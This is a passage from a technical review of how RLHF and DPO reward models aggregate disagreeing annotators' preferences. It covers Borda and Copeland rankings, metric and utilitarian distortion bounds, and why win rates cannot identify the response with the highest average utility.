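d(j, y) ≤ d(j, x) + d(i, x) + d(i, y)

If i likes both responses and j likes x, all three terms on the right are small, so j must like y as well.

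This is easy to violate. Suppose the prompt asks how mortgage interest works. Response x explains it in plain words, while response y uses equations. People with some mathematical training are happy with either but slightly prefer the equations. Everyone else can follow only the plain version.

| Group | Share of people | Cost of x (plain words) | Cost of y (equations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 60% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
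| Untrained | 40% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.016 | 0.406 |

The triangle inequality would limit the untrained group's cost for y to 0.04. Instead it is 1, and the cost of the majority's choice is about 25 times that of the alternative. With a 60% majority, this ratio cannot exceed 2.33 in any population that satisfies the inequality.

The inequality fails here because one group barely notices a difference that matters a lot to the other. The same can happen with a second language, a food allergy, or an answer that relies on an image a blind user cannot see. In a metric space, someone who is indifferent between two very different responses must be some distance from both, so the model cannot represent people who are easy to please.

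The assumption is more plausible when people want different amounts of the same thing, such as length or formality. Someone who wants a 200-word answer is unlikely to strongly like both a 20-word answer and a 2,000-word one. The assumption may also hold for political answers, since spatial models were developed for political choices, but only if people care about the same issues.

Cai, Frank and colleagues defend the framework on other grounds. The voting rule has no access to the distances, so a guarantee has to hold in every space that fits the rankings. They argue that the aim is less to describe reality with a particular space than to show that a rule behaves reasonably in all of them. The search for better bounds has also led to new rules, such as Plurality Veto. This is a good reason to use metric distortion to compare rules, but it does not justify expecting a trained model to lose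 at most a factor of 3, because the guarantee does not cover populations like the one in the mortgage example.

### A low cost ratio can hide a large loss of welfare

Even where the triangle inequality holds, a bound on average cost can guarantee little average utility. Suppose cost is 1 minus utility. If the best response has an average utility of 0.99, its average cost is 0.01, and a distortion of 3 guarantees an average utility of at least 0.97. If the best response has an average utility of 0.7, the guarantee falls to 0.1. Once the best average utility is two thirds or less, the bound allows a response that gives everyone zero utility.

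The example of the majority with little at stake, in which A averaged 0.30 and B averaged 0.64, falls into this range. Its costs satisfy the triangle inequality, so it can occur even when preferences have a geometric structure. A, the majority's choice, has an average cost of 0.70, which is 1.94 times B's 0.36, and a model that chooses A still loses more than half of the achievable average utility. Metric guarantees are therefore most informative when some response suits nearly everyone and least informative on contested prompts.

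### Utilities that depend on features

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* keeps the idea of a shared space but measures welfare directly. Each response has a list of q features, such as detail or warmth, and each person has a weight for every feature. The utility of a response is the sum of its features multiplied by the person's weights:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_q x_q

All the numbers are non-negative, and each list adds up to 1. Each person's weights must also be a mixture of the feature lists of the available responses. This guarantees that everyone's favourite response is worth at least 1/q to them, which excludes anyone whom none of the responses would help.

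The resulting bounds depend on q, not on the number of responses. With known features, the best lottery has a distortion of order √q. One rule that achieves this chooses between two methods with equal probability. The first mixes responses so that their average features are as evenly balanced as possible, which guarantees an average utility of at least 1/q. The second draws a group of about √q responses from a stable lottery and picks one at random. On average, at most about 1/√q of people prefer the best response to everything in such a group, so the second method does well when the best response has a high average utility. The first method covers the remaining cases. The combined rule loses at most a factor of 2√q.

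Without a lottery, the loss is larger. The lower bound on distortion for deterministic rules is of order q², and the best deterministic rule in the paper achieves order q³ by selecting the strongest response in each feature and holding a plurality vote among them. If the features are unknown, a lottery can still achieve order q, while for random dictatorship the paper proves only that distortion lies between order q and order q³.

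Bounds based on q suit language models better than bounds based on m, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and each version raises m but not q. The gain is still modest for realistic features. Text embeddings, which represent a response as a list of numbers, often have about 1,000 dimensions, which makes 2√q about 63.

Linear utilities do not avoid the problem with tolerant users either. The paper notes that, under this normalisation, costs defined as 1 minus utility satisfy the triangle inequality. Someone who cares equally about two features gets a utility of only 0.5 from a response that has just one of them, so nobody can be fully satisfied by two very different responses. The same populations therefore allow a distortion of about 2.12 when a lottery is judged by costs, but at least order √q when it is judged by average utility. Much of the apparent benefit of geometry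 comes from measuring distortion with costs instead of average utility.

The paper also computed worst-case losses for two real datasets, film ratings from MovieLens and a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. Rules that minimised the worst-case loss for the given votes did better than all the standard rules, and their advantage seemed to grow with the number of features. The worst-case loss fell as features were added, although the theoretical lower bound rises. Both tests were small, with at most 25 options, and both assumed the linear model. They show that typical votes can lead to much smaller losses than the worst votes do. They do not show that people's utilities for a chatbot's answers are linear in any known set of features.

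## Which voting rule does a reward model carry out?

Training a reward model applies a voting rule, even though the developer never picks one. The fitted scores rank the responses, and when annotators disagree, that ranking favours some annotators over others. A Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule, which in the classical setting could elect an option worth nothing to anybody. The rule is the same when annotators' choices are noisy, but the noise limits how much welfare can be lost.

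### A freely fitted reward ranks by Borda score

The comparison distribution μ is the distribution from which the developer draws the two responses that an annotator compares. The Borda score of a response x is its average win rate against a response drawn from μ:

Borda(x) = Σ μ(y) · p(x ≻ y)

Here p(x ≻ y) is the win rate of x over y. The sum includes x itself, with p(x ≻ x) = 1/2. If μ is uniform and people rank without error, this score gives the same order as the classical rule.

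Suppose now that every response has its own free score, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from μ. The fit then minimises

L(r) = − Σ μ(x) · μ(y) · p(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y))

with one term for every ordered pair. The theorem is that r(x) > r(y) exactly when Borda(x) > Borda(y).

To prove it, take the derivative of L with respect to r(x). The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and the win rates of x over y and of y over x add up to 1, so most of the terms cancel and leave

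μ(x) · Σ μ(y) · [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y)]

At the minimum this is zero for every x, which means that

Σ μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Borda(x)

Let f(t) = Σ μ(y) · σ(t − r(y)). Every term increases with t, so f is strictly increasing. By the equation above, f(r(x)) = Borda(x) for every response x. A response with a higher reward therefore always has a higher Borda score, which completes the proof.

The left side of the last equation is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for x. The model therefore matches each response's actual average win rate, although it can be wrong about particular pairs. The proof also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite, which fails if some response wins every comparison. A small penalty on large scores, weighted by μ, keeps them finite without changing the ranking, because it only adds another increasing term to f.

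Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. All assumed that a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. The proof does not need that assumption, and Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues published a version close to the modern one in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF, where it matters because the win rates come from many people with different utilities.

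In the exact solution for RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response x by a factor proportional to e^(r(x)/λ), so responses with higher Borda scores get larger factors. The response with the highest score may still be rare after training if the reference policy hardly ever produced it. The theorem also covers DPO if the policy can take any form. Gölz and colleagues add that leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to many users' votes, also in effect rank by Borda score.

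Borda favours responses that do reasonably well against most alternatives. A response that some people love and others reject tends to rank lower, even if it would win a direct vote. Defenders see this as a preference for compromise, but Halpern and colleagues note critics' objection that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

### The same people, a different winner

The Borda score depends on μ, which describes the developer's sampling, not people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40% rank them b, c, a, all without error. Then a beats both b and c by 60 to 40, and b beats c unanimously.

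| Response | Place for the 60% | Place for the 40% | Borda score, μ uniform | Borda score, μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | third | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| b | second | first | 0.633 | 0.505 |
| c | third | second | 0.300 | 0.230 |

With μ uniform, b wins 40% of the time against a, half the time against itself and always against c, for an average of 0.633. If c makes up only 10% of the draws, b's wins against c count for less and a has the higher average.

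The people and their opinions are the same in both cases, but the fitted rewards differ. In the uniform case, b scores about 0.31 above a, and in the other case it scores about 0.21 below a. If the reference policy produces each response a third of the time and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the trained model gives b about 95% of the time in the first case and a about 89% in the second.

For any μ, a's Borda score minus b's is 0.1 − 0.5 · μ(c), so b wins whenever c makes up more than 20% of the draws. The minority ranks c between b and a, and using the Borda score amounts to guessing from this that the minority's preference for b over a is strong. The guess is reasonable, but its weight in the score depends on how often c happened to be drawn.

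### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several labels for each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and treat the minority's labels as noise. With enough annotators per pair, this turns every win rate into 1 or 0 before the reward model is fitted. The Borda score of x is then the share of draws from μ that x beats by majority, and ranking by this score is the Copeland rule when μ is uniform.

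In the example, a now wins whatever μ is. The same holds for any response that beats every other by majority, so relabelling removes one way sampling can change the winner. However, it also treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win.

The voting rule also depends on the number of annotators. When 60% of people prefer a to b, a panel of three picks a about 65% of the time and a panel of five about 68% of the time. In the uniform case, b still has the higher Borda score with panels of three, but a overtakes it with panels of five. A developer with small panels is therefore using a rule between the two, perhaps without knowing it.

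Changing the loss function can have the same effect as relabelling. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that Xiao, Shi and colleagues did this in 2025 by weighting each term of the Bradley-Terry loss according to which response the majority prefers. The resulting reward follows every majority preference if those preferences form a consistent order and each response's score can be set independently of the others.

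### Near-duplicate responses

A language model usually supplies the candidates for comparison, and it tends to produce the same few answers in many wordings. Suppose it produces 20 different texts for one prompt, of which nine are wordings of answer a, nine of answer b and two of answer c. If the developer draws uniformly from the texts, the distribution over answers is μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and a wins. If the developer merges the wordings first, μ is uniform over the three answers and b wins.

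Exact copies are easy to merge, but it is harder to decide when two texts that differ in length, order or detail are the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, therefore ask for a reward that is robust to approximate clones. If a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two should receive nearly equal rewards and all other rewards should hardly change. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit does not have this property.

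The remedy changes the weights in the loss. It places all responses in a bounded space where distance measures dissimilarity, and gives each candidate a weight equal to the share of the space nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two candidates' weights, and a small penalty keeps the rewards finite. Nine wordings of *a* share one region, so together they count about as much as a single wording. The guarantee holds if win rates change smoothly across the space.

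This makes the result stable but not neutral. In the example, b wins if c's region covers more than a fifth of the space, and a wins if it covers less, so the choice of embedding and distance now determines the winner, as the sampling did before. A developer can at least inspect and defend that choice, which is hard to do for the number of paraphrases a model happened to produce.

### Ranking a response below one that everybody likes less

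A freely fitted reward never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to a third response also prefers x to that response. So x does at least as well as y against every other response and beats y directly, which gives x a higher Borda score.

Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because they compute all scores from the same parameters. The simplest case is a linear reward, a weighted sum of the response's features. A developer gets one by freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how such a reward can go wrong. The table fills in numbers for one annotator, who gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The developer requires the reward's two weights to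 form a vector of length 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Annotator's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator ranks the responses x, z, y, but the fitted reward ranks them x, y, z. Two of the three comparisons involve x, and in both the responses differ by about 1 in the first feature. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on that feature, about 0.998 compared with 0.055 on the second. Ranking z above y would require more weight on the second feature than on the first, which would increase the loss on the two comparisons with x by more than it reduced the loss on the comparison between y and z.

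Without the limit on length, the fit could scale up the annotator's own weights and get all three comparisons right. Disagreement between several annotators keeps the weights small even without that limit. When some prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, the loss penalizes a large reward difference in either direction.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in 2024 that linear rewards can violate unanimity in this way under the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. Their counterexample has two groups of annotators and six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy reduce it to four responses and show that the Bradley-Terry loss cannot violate unanimity with three responses unless the responses' features lie on a line. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect parameter value in the original proof, but they say a correction establishes the theorem.

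These proofs show that the fit can reverse a unanimous preference, but not that the reversal loses much welfare. The counterexamples with several annotators put the unanimous pair very close together in feature space, so annotators whose utilities are linear in the features hardly care which of the two wins. Unanimity is also rare in a large population. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one response is better on all of them.

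Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals happen in practice, using data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements for groups discussing a political question. In each group, five people ranked four statements. On samples of 500 questions, a linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The second figure is harder to interpret because a Borda ranking sometimes goes against a majority even with free scores, as it does with a and b above.

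### Larger models, better data and other ways of fitting

Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. It can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more units, at least for some finite bound on the parameters. Their counterexample for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The construction needs more responses as the degree rises, but an open-ended prompt has plenty of them. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

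Changing the data works better, at least for linear rewards. Each comparison gives a vector, the difference between the two responses' features. If these vectors have equal lengths and evenly spread directions, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about responses that nobody compared. By symmetry, each annotator's share of the loss then depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and the angle between it and the annotator's own weight vector, and the loss falls as the angle narrows. If the reward reversed a unanimous preference, turning its weight vector towards the direction of that preference would narrow the angle for every annotator, so the reward could not have been the best fit.

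Covering directions evenly is not enough when the lengths of the differences vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, but covering directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Even under these ideal conditions, the reward model can still violate majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy are not sure that this is a fault. If two groups want different things, following every majority would make the reward jump from one group's wishes to the other's as their shares cross 50%, and a developer may prefer a gradual change.

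Other remedies replace the standard fit. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proposed a rule that fills a ranking from the top in Copeland order. It gives a response the next position only if some linear reward can rank it there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and matches the majority preferences when they form a consistent order, but it assumes each annotator's ranking comes from a linear utility.

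Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption by adding a separate correction to each response's linear score. Linear programming finds the smallest total correction that respects all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as their method can keep when those preferences form a cycle. The corrections are useless for responses outside the data, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. The developer then deploys only the linear part. On the Habermas Machine data, it reversed 0.4% of unanimous preferences and 1.7% of other majority preferences. These rates are much lower than those of the Bradley-Terry fit, but they measure agreement with the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show that the method ranks new responses any better.

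The features also limit what a reward can express, since responses with identical features must get identical rewards. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) compares a reward's loss with that of a perfect predictor of win rates and splits the excess into two parts. The first is embedding loss, which arises when the features merge responses that annotators can tell apart, and the second is agreement cost, which arises when no single score per response can match the win rates that remain after this merging.

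Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with a win rate of two thirds. To match these rates, each winner's reward would have to be log 2 above the loser's. This is impossible because the differences would add up to 3 · log 2 around the cycle, and they must add up to zero. All three responses have a Borda score of one half, so the fit gives them equal rewards, and the entire excess loss is agreement cost. If the features merge x and z, the merged response wins half its comparisons with y. The rewards are again equal and the excess loss is the same, but all of it is now embedding loss.

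Dong and colleagues prove that as features become finer, the lower bound on the embedding loss never rises and the lower bound on the agreement cost never falls. They find a similar trade-off for DPO. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They also argue that training the features and the reward together won't necessarily find that point.

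This is weak evidence for choosing coarse features. If a finer set keeps every distinction that a coarser set makes, a reward built on it can match any reward built on the coarser one, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. The increase in the experiments probably reflects imperfect fitting. But neither finer features nor more comparisons can make a reward model reproduce a circle of majorities, because the model gives each response only one score.

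## Why can unlimited comparisons fail to identify the best response?

A developer could avoid the limits of a single score by using win rates directly instead of a reward model, but even exact win rates for every pair may not show which response has the highest average utility. Win rates reflect the strength of preferences only because people choose inconsistently, and they understate the strongest preferences.

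### What noise reveals

To find a plausible value for choice sharpness, β, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone comparing a worthless response with a perfect one picks the worthless one 1% of the time. Then β is the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.01, or about 4.6.

In the earlier example, 60% of people value A at 0.5 and B at 0.4, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. At β = 4.6, A's win rate is about 0.37, so B, the better response, wins. This happens because the majority only slightly prefers A and chooses almost at random, while the minority strongly prefers B and almost always chooses it.

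The next table shows how much one person adds to the vote for the response they prefer, again at β = 4.6. The lead is the probability that the person chooses that response, minus one half.

| Utility gap | Better response chosen | Lead | Lead divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.1% | 0.011 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 0.113 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 0.409 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.490 | 0.49 |

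The last column would be constant if the lead grew in proportion to the utility gap, but a gap of 1 produces a lead only 4.3 times as large as a gap of 0.1. This is because the logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens as choices become nearly certain. Someone who already picks B 99% of the time can add almost no weight to B, however much they care. Error-free votes reveal even less about the size of the gap, because every gap then produces the same lead of 0.5.

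This flattening can still make the worse response win. Suppose the minority shrinks from 40% to 15%. A then averages 0.425 and B averages 0.49, but A wins 52% of comparisons. A wins despite its lower average whenever the minority is between about 9% and 19% of the population. A would also win 52% of comparisons if everyone valued it about 0.02 more than B, in which case it would be the better response. More comparisons would measure the 52% more precisely, but they would not distinguish between these two cases.

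### A tangent and a chord

The last column of the table also limits how misleading a vote can be. Let t be the gap u(x) − u(y) for one person, and suppose it lies between 0 and 1. The lead of x is then σ(βt) − 1/2. Over this range the curve bends downwards, so it lies below its tangent at t = 0 and above the chord, the straight line joining its points at t = 0 and t = 1:

β · ℓ · t ≤ σ(βt) − 1/2 ≤ β · L · t

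Here L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. At β = 4.6, the tangent has slope βL = 1.15 and the chord has slope βℓ = 0.49. For negative gaps the curve is the mirror image, so the chord lies above it and the tangent below.

The linearisation lemma of Gölz and colleagues extends these limits from one person's utilities to the averages for a whole population. For any two responses x and y,

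β · (ℓ · AvgUtil(x) − L · AvgUtil(y)) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ · AvgUtil(y))

The proof of the upper bound starts with one person. If they like x at least as much as y, the tangent limits their lead for x to β · L · (u(x) − u(y)). Since ℓ is smaller than L and u(y) is not negative, replacing L · u(y) with ℓ · u(y) cannot lower this limit, which becomes β · (L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)). If they prefer y, the chord limits their lead for x to β · ℓ · (u(x) − u(y)), which is negative. Replacing ℓ · u(x) with L · u(x) cannot lower this limit either, and it gives the same expression. The expression is linear in the two utilities, so averaging it over the population replaces each utility with its average. Swapping x and y gives the lower bound.

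If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the middle term is at least zero, so L · AvgUtil(x) is at least ℓ · AvgUtil(y). The loser's average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times the winner's, or 2.35 times at β = 4.6. This factor limits how much welfare a majority vote between two responses can lose.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* derives the same limit for two candidates and shows that Copeland's rule loses at most twice as much with any number of candidates. As with metric distortion, this bound is tighter than the one from applying the two-candidate limit twice. At β = 4.6, it allows a factor of 4.7 instead of about 5.5.

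### A minority that values only one response

No method can guarantee a factor below L/ℓ if each user makes only one comparison and there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which every gap is either as large as possible or very small. A small minority values response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority values a at 0 and every other response at a small ε. The table uses β = 4.6 and ε = 0.01.

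| Group | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of each other response | Picks a over another response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2.3% | 1 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Majority | 97.7% | 0 | 0.01 | 48.9% |
| Average | | 0.0229 | 0.0098 | 50.0% |

The minority's strong preference for response *a* exactly offsets the majority's slight preference against it, so *a* wins half of its comparisons with every other response. Nobody has a preference among the other responses, so those comparisons are also split evenly. Yet *a* is about 2.35 times as good as any of them.

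For general β and ε, the votes balance when the minority's share is

(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1)

The ratio of the average utilities is then

AvgUtil(a) / AvgUtil(other) = (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (ε · (σ(β) − 1/2))

As ε shrinks, (σ(βε) − 1/2)/ε approaches β/4, the slope of the tangent. The ratio therefore approaches

L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues report 2.34 for the case of 1% errors because they do not round β up to 4.6.

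### Why more data cannot help

Any of the m responses could be the valuable response a, which gives m versions of the population. In every version, whichever pair the developer shows, each response is equally likely to win. The comparisons are also independent because each comes from a different person. The data therefore have the same distribution in all m versions, so a method's probability of choosing any given response is the same in every version. These probabilities add up to 1 across the responses, so at least one response is chosen with probability 1/m or less. If m is large, the method almost always misses that response in the version where it is the valuable one.

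A uniform random guess is the best a developer can do against all the versions at once. With two responses, it picks the better one half the time and loses only a factor of 1.40. The loss is 2.07 with ten responses and 2.32 with a hundred. It levels off at L/ℓ, whereas in the classical setting it keeps growing with the number of responses. Gölz and colleagues show that NLHF never loses more than a factor of L/ℓ, so no lower bound that holds for all methods can be higher.

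Knowing β would not help the developer, and neither would even knowing that the population must be one of these m versions. Gölz and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), who found that the best policy is indeterminate when the developer doesn't know which model of choice people follow. In their own result, the developer knows the model but still can't identify the best policy because people disagree with each other.

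Brodkey and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every sample size, even if the developer uses earlier answers to choose which pair to show next. It also holds for a model that adapts its responses to account information, as long as that information is unrelated to users' preferences.

The construction places no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference policy. Distortion is the worst case over all KL limits, so the full bound still applies. The loss can be smaller under a tight limit. For example, when the KL limit τ is 0, every method returns the reference policy and the ratio is 1.

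### How much depends on choice sharpness

The lower bound is close to 1 when people choose very inconsistently and grows roughly as β/2 when they make few mistakes.

| Choice sharpness β | Errors when the gap is 1 | Smallest factor any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 |
| 100 | almost none | 50 |

At low β, even the largest utility gap stays on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, so votes are almost proportional to utility. The table assumes unlimited data, however, so it doesn't give developers a reason to look for careless annotators. Suppose everyone values x 0.1 more than y. The lead of x reaches two standard errors after about 80 comparisons at β = 4.6, but after about 160,000 at β = 0.1, where the bound is only 1.001.

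The construction is also extreme in that all its responses have average utility close to zero, and choosing the wrong one lowers average utility by only 0.013. A developer who cares about absolute differences may consider the ratio of 2.35 unimportant here.

Win rates of 50% can also hide larger differences in average value. Suppose that 41% of people value a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 59% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.36. At β = 4.6, the 59% pick another response over a 84% of the time, which again makes every win rate 50%. Response a now averages 0.41 and the others 0.21. This difference of 0.20 is about the largest that win rates of 50% can hide at this β. The ratio of the averages is 1.93, lower than in the worst case, but the model would still lose a substantial amount of welfare.

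### When each person makes several comparisons

The relabelling argument holds only if every answer comes from a different person. If each user compares two pairs, their answers may be correlated in a way that reveals a. In the construction with ε = 0.01, suppose that everyone compares a with two other responses and that the errors in a person's two answers are independent. Members of the minority nearly always pick a both times. Across the population, 25.6% of people do so, compared with the 25% expected if the answers were two fair coin tosses. With enough data, a developer could detect this difference and identify a.

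Gölz and colleagues call a rule that exploits such correlations "arguably unnatural" and show that many ordinary rules cannot benefit from them. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. If a rule gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m, the same lower bound applies to that rule no matter how many comparisons each person makes. Both the Borda rule and maximal lotteries satisfy this condition, so the bound covers RLHF and NLHF.

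The proof changes the population only slightly. If the majority values the other responses at 0.0101 instead of 0.01, a wins 49.99% of its comparisons with each of them. With enough data, a is then clearly a Condorcet loser, so the rule must give it almost no probability, even though it is still 2.32 times as good as any other response. Gölz and colleagues add that the bound also holds under other conditions, such as when the rule gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to a response that beats every other by majority.

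In this population, response *a* is the best on average but loses every vote, so a rule that follows the majority principle rejects it. Few people would object to that rejection, but the majority principle is partly responsible for the welfare loss, because a rule that ignored it could use the additional answers to find *a*. Those answers also have limits. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations whose repeated comparisons have the same distribution but whose rankings by average utility are opposite.

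### Only a linear link would remove the problem

A link function F turns a utility gap into a probability of choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, F(t) = σ(βt). Suppose instead that people chose x over y with probability

1/2 + (u(x) − u(y))/2

Averaging over the population would give

p(x ≻ y) = 1/2 + (AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y))/2

In the population with a 60% majority, A would win 33% of its comparisons with B, which is 0.17 short of 50%. A developer could double that shortfall to recover the exact difference between the averages, 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34, without knowing who cast which vote. The randomly voting Mars rovers of Caragiannis and Procaccia benefit from the same property.

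Halpern and colleagues state that unless the link function F is linear, win rates cannot reliably identify the response with the highest average utility, even when there are only two responses.

Let G(t) = F(t) − 1/2 be the lead that a utility gap of t produces. If F is not linear, G(t)/t is not constant, so there are two gaps, s and t, for which G(s)/s is smaller than G(t)/t. Let some people prefer x by s and the rest prefer y by t, and choose the sizes of the two groups so that their leads cancel and the vote is even. Then x has the higher average utility, because its supporters have more utility at stake for each unit of lead. Swapping x and y gives a second population with the same even vote, in which y is better, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine which response is better.

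The shape of the link also affects how much welfare can be lost. Statisticians often replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which also bends downwards for positive gaps, so the same tangent and chord argument applies. If the error rate for a gap of 1 is again 1%, the factor is 1.89 instead of 2.34. The two curves give the same error rate when preferences are strongest, but different error rates when people have little at stake. A developer who knows only how often people err when their preferences are strongest therefore can't calculate the exact bound.

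### Earlier work on mixtures of rankings

Statisticians had already studied a closely related problem, which is whether data from a divided population determine the types of people in it and each type's share. They give each type its own model of choice, and they call the mixture of types non-identifiable if different types or shares would produce exactly the same data.

Much of this work uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to rankings. A person ranks option x first with probability proportional to e^(βu(x)), then chooses second place from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia, in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), proved that even complete rankings of five options cannot always identify a mixture of four types. They warned that anyone fitting such a mixture must interpret its parameters carefully.

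*MoPLEx* (2026) applies this work to language models. Rankings of m responses cannot always identify a mixture of k types when m is at most 2k − 1, so pairs cannot always identify a mixture of two or more types. In a synthetic experiment with a small language model, training on pairs did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four types. Training on longer rankings recovered them.

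One of the paper's examples has two equally large groups, one ranking four responses A, B, C, D and the other ranking them B, A, D, C. If nobody makes mistakes, two equally large groups that rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same pairwise win rates, so comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. This ambiguity does not reduce welfare if a response's utility depends only on its place in a person's ranking, because each response then has the same average utility in both cases. Non-identifiability alone therefore does not show that a developer will choose badly. Gölz and colleagues add a measure of how much it can reduce average utility.

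*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types is generically identifiable. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never be among them. The construction with the 2.3% minority has only two types, but it is one of these exceptions because its utilities are chosen to make every comparison exactly even.

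The theorem of Zhang and colleagues applies when the population consists of exactly two types, which a developer has no reason to assume about millions of users. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the lower bound depends on an unlikely coincidence. With m responses there are only m(m − 1)/2 win rates, while a population with no limit on the number of types can have any number of parameters. Populations close to an exception are also hard to identify, because their win rates differ so little that a developer would need an enormous number of comparisons to distinguish them.

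## How much welfare can RLHF and DPO lose?

No method can guarantee a loss below a factor of L/ℓ, which is 2.35 at a choice sharpness of β = 4.6. RLHF can lose more, and how much more depends on which responses the developer shows annotators and which policies the KL limit allows.

### Without a KL limit

If the policy is unconstrained, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward, which also has the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this response, w, is worse than the best response, x*, by at most a factor of (L/ℓ)². Their proof applies the linearisation lemma twice.

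Write AvgUtil(μ) for the average utility of a response drawn from the comparison distribution. Averaging the lemma's upper bound for w, and its lower bound for x*, over opponents drawn from μ gives

Borda(w) − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · AvgUtil(w) − ℓ · AvgUtil(μ))

Borda(x*) − 1/2 ≥ β · (ℓ · AvgUtil(x*) − L · AvgUtil(μ))

Borda scores average one half over μ, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. The highest score is therefore at least one half, and the first inequality gives AvgUtil(μ) ≤ (L/ℓ) · AvgUtil(w). Since w also scores at least as high as x*, the two inequalities together give

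ℓ · AvgUtil(x*) ≤ L · AvgUtil(w) + (L − ℓ) · AvgUtil(μ)

Replacing AvgUtil(μ) with its limit turns the right side into (L²/ℓ) · AvgUtil(w), and dividing by ℓ completes the proof. At β = 4.6 the bound is 5.5.

The last inequality also shows where the second factor comes from. RLHF can lose more than a factor of 2L/ℓ − 1, or 3.69, only if the winner is worse than a typical response drawn from μ, so that the developer would have done better to pick one of the sampled responses at random.

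Noise makes any such bound possible. In the earlier four-option election, where the classical Borda rule had an infinite loss, noise would make people who value two options at zero choose between them at random. At β = 4.6, the worthless option that won would therefore lose 66% of its comparisons with each of the others.

Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which grows in proportion to β. The table gives both bounds for the worst possible μ.

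| Choice sharpness β | RLHF can lose at least | RLHF can lose at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 3.15 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 100 | 97 | 2,500 |

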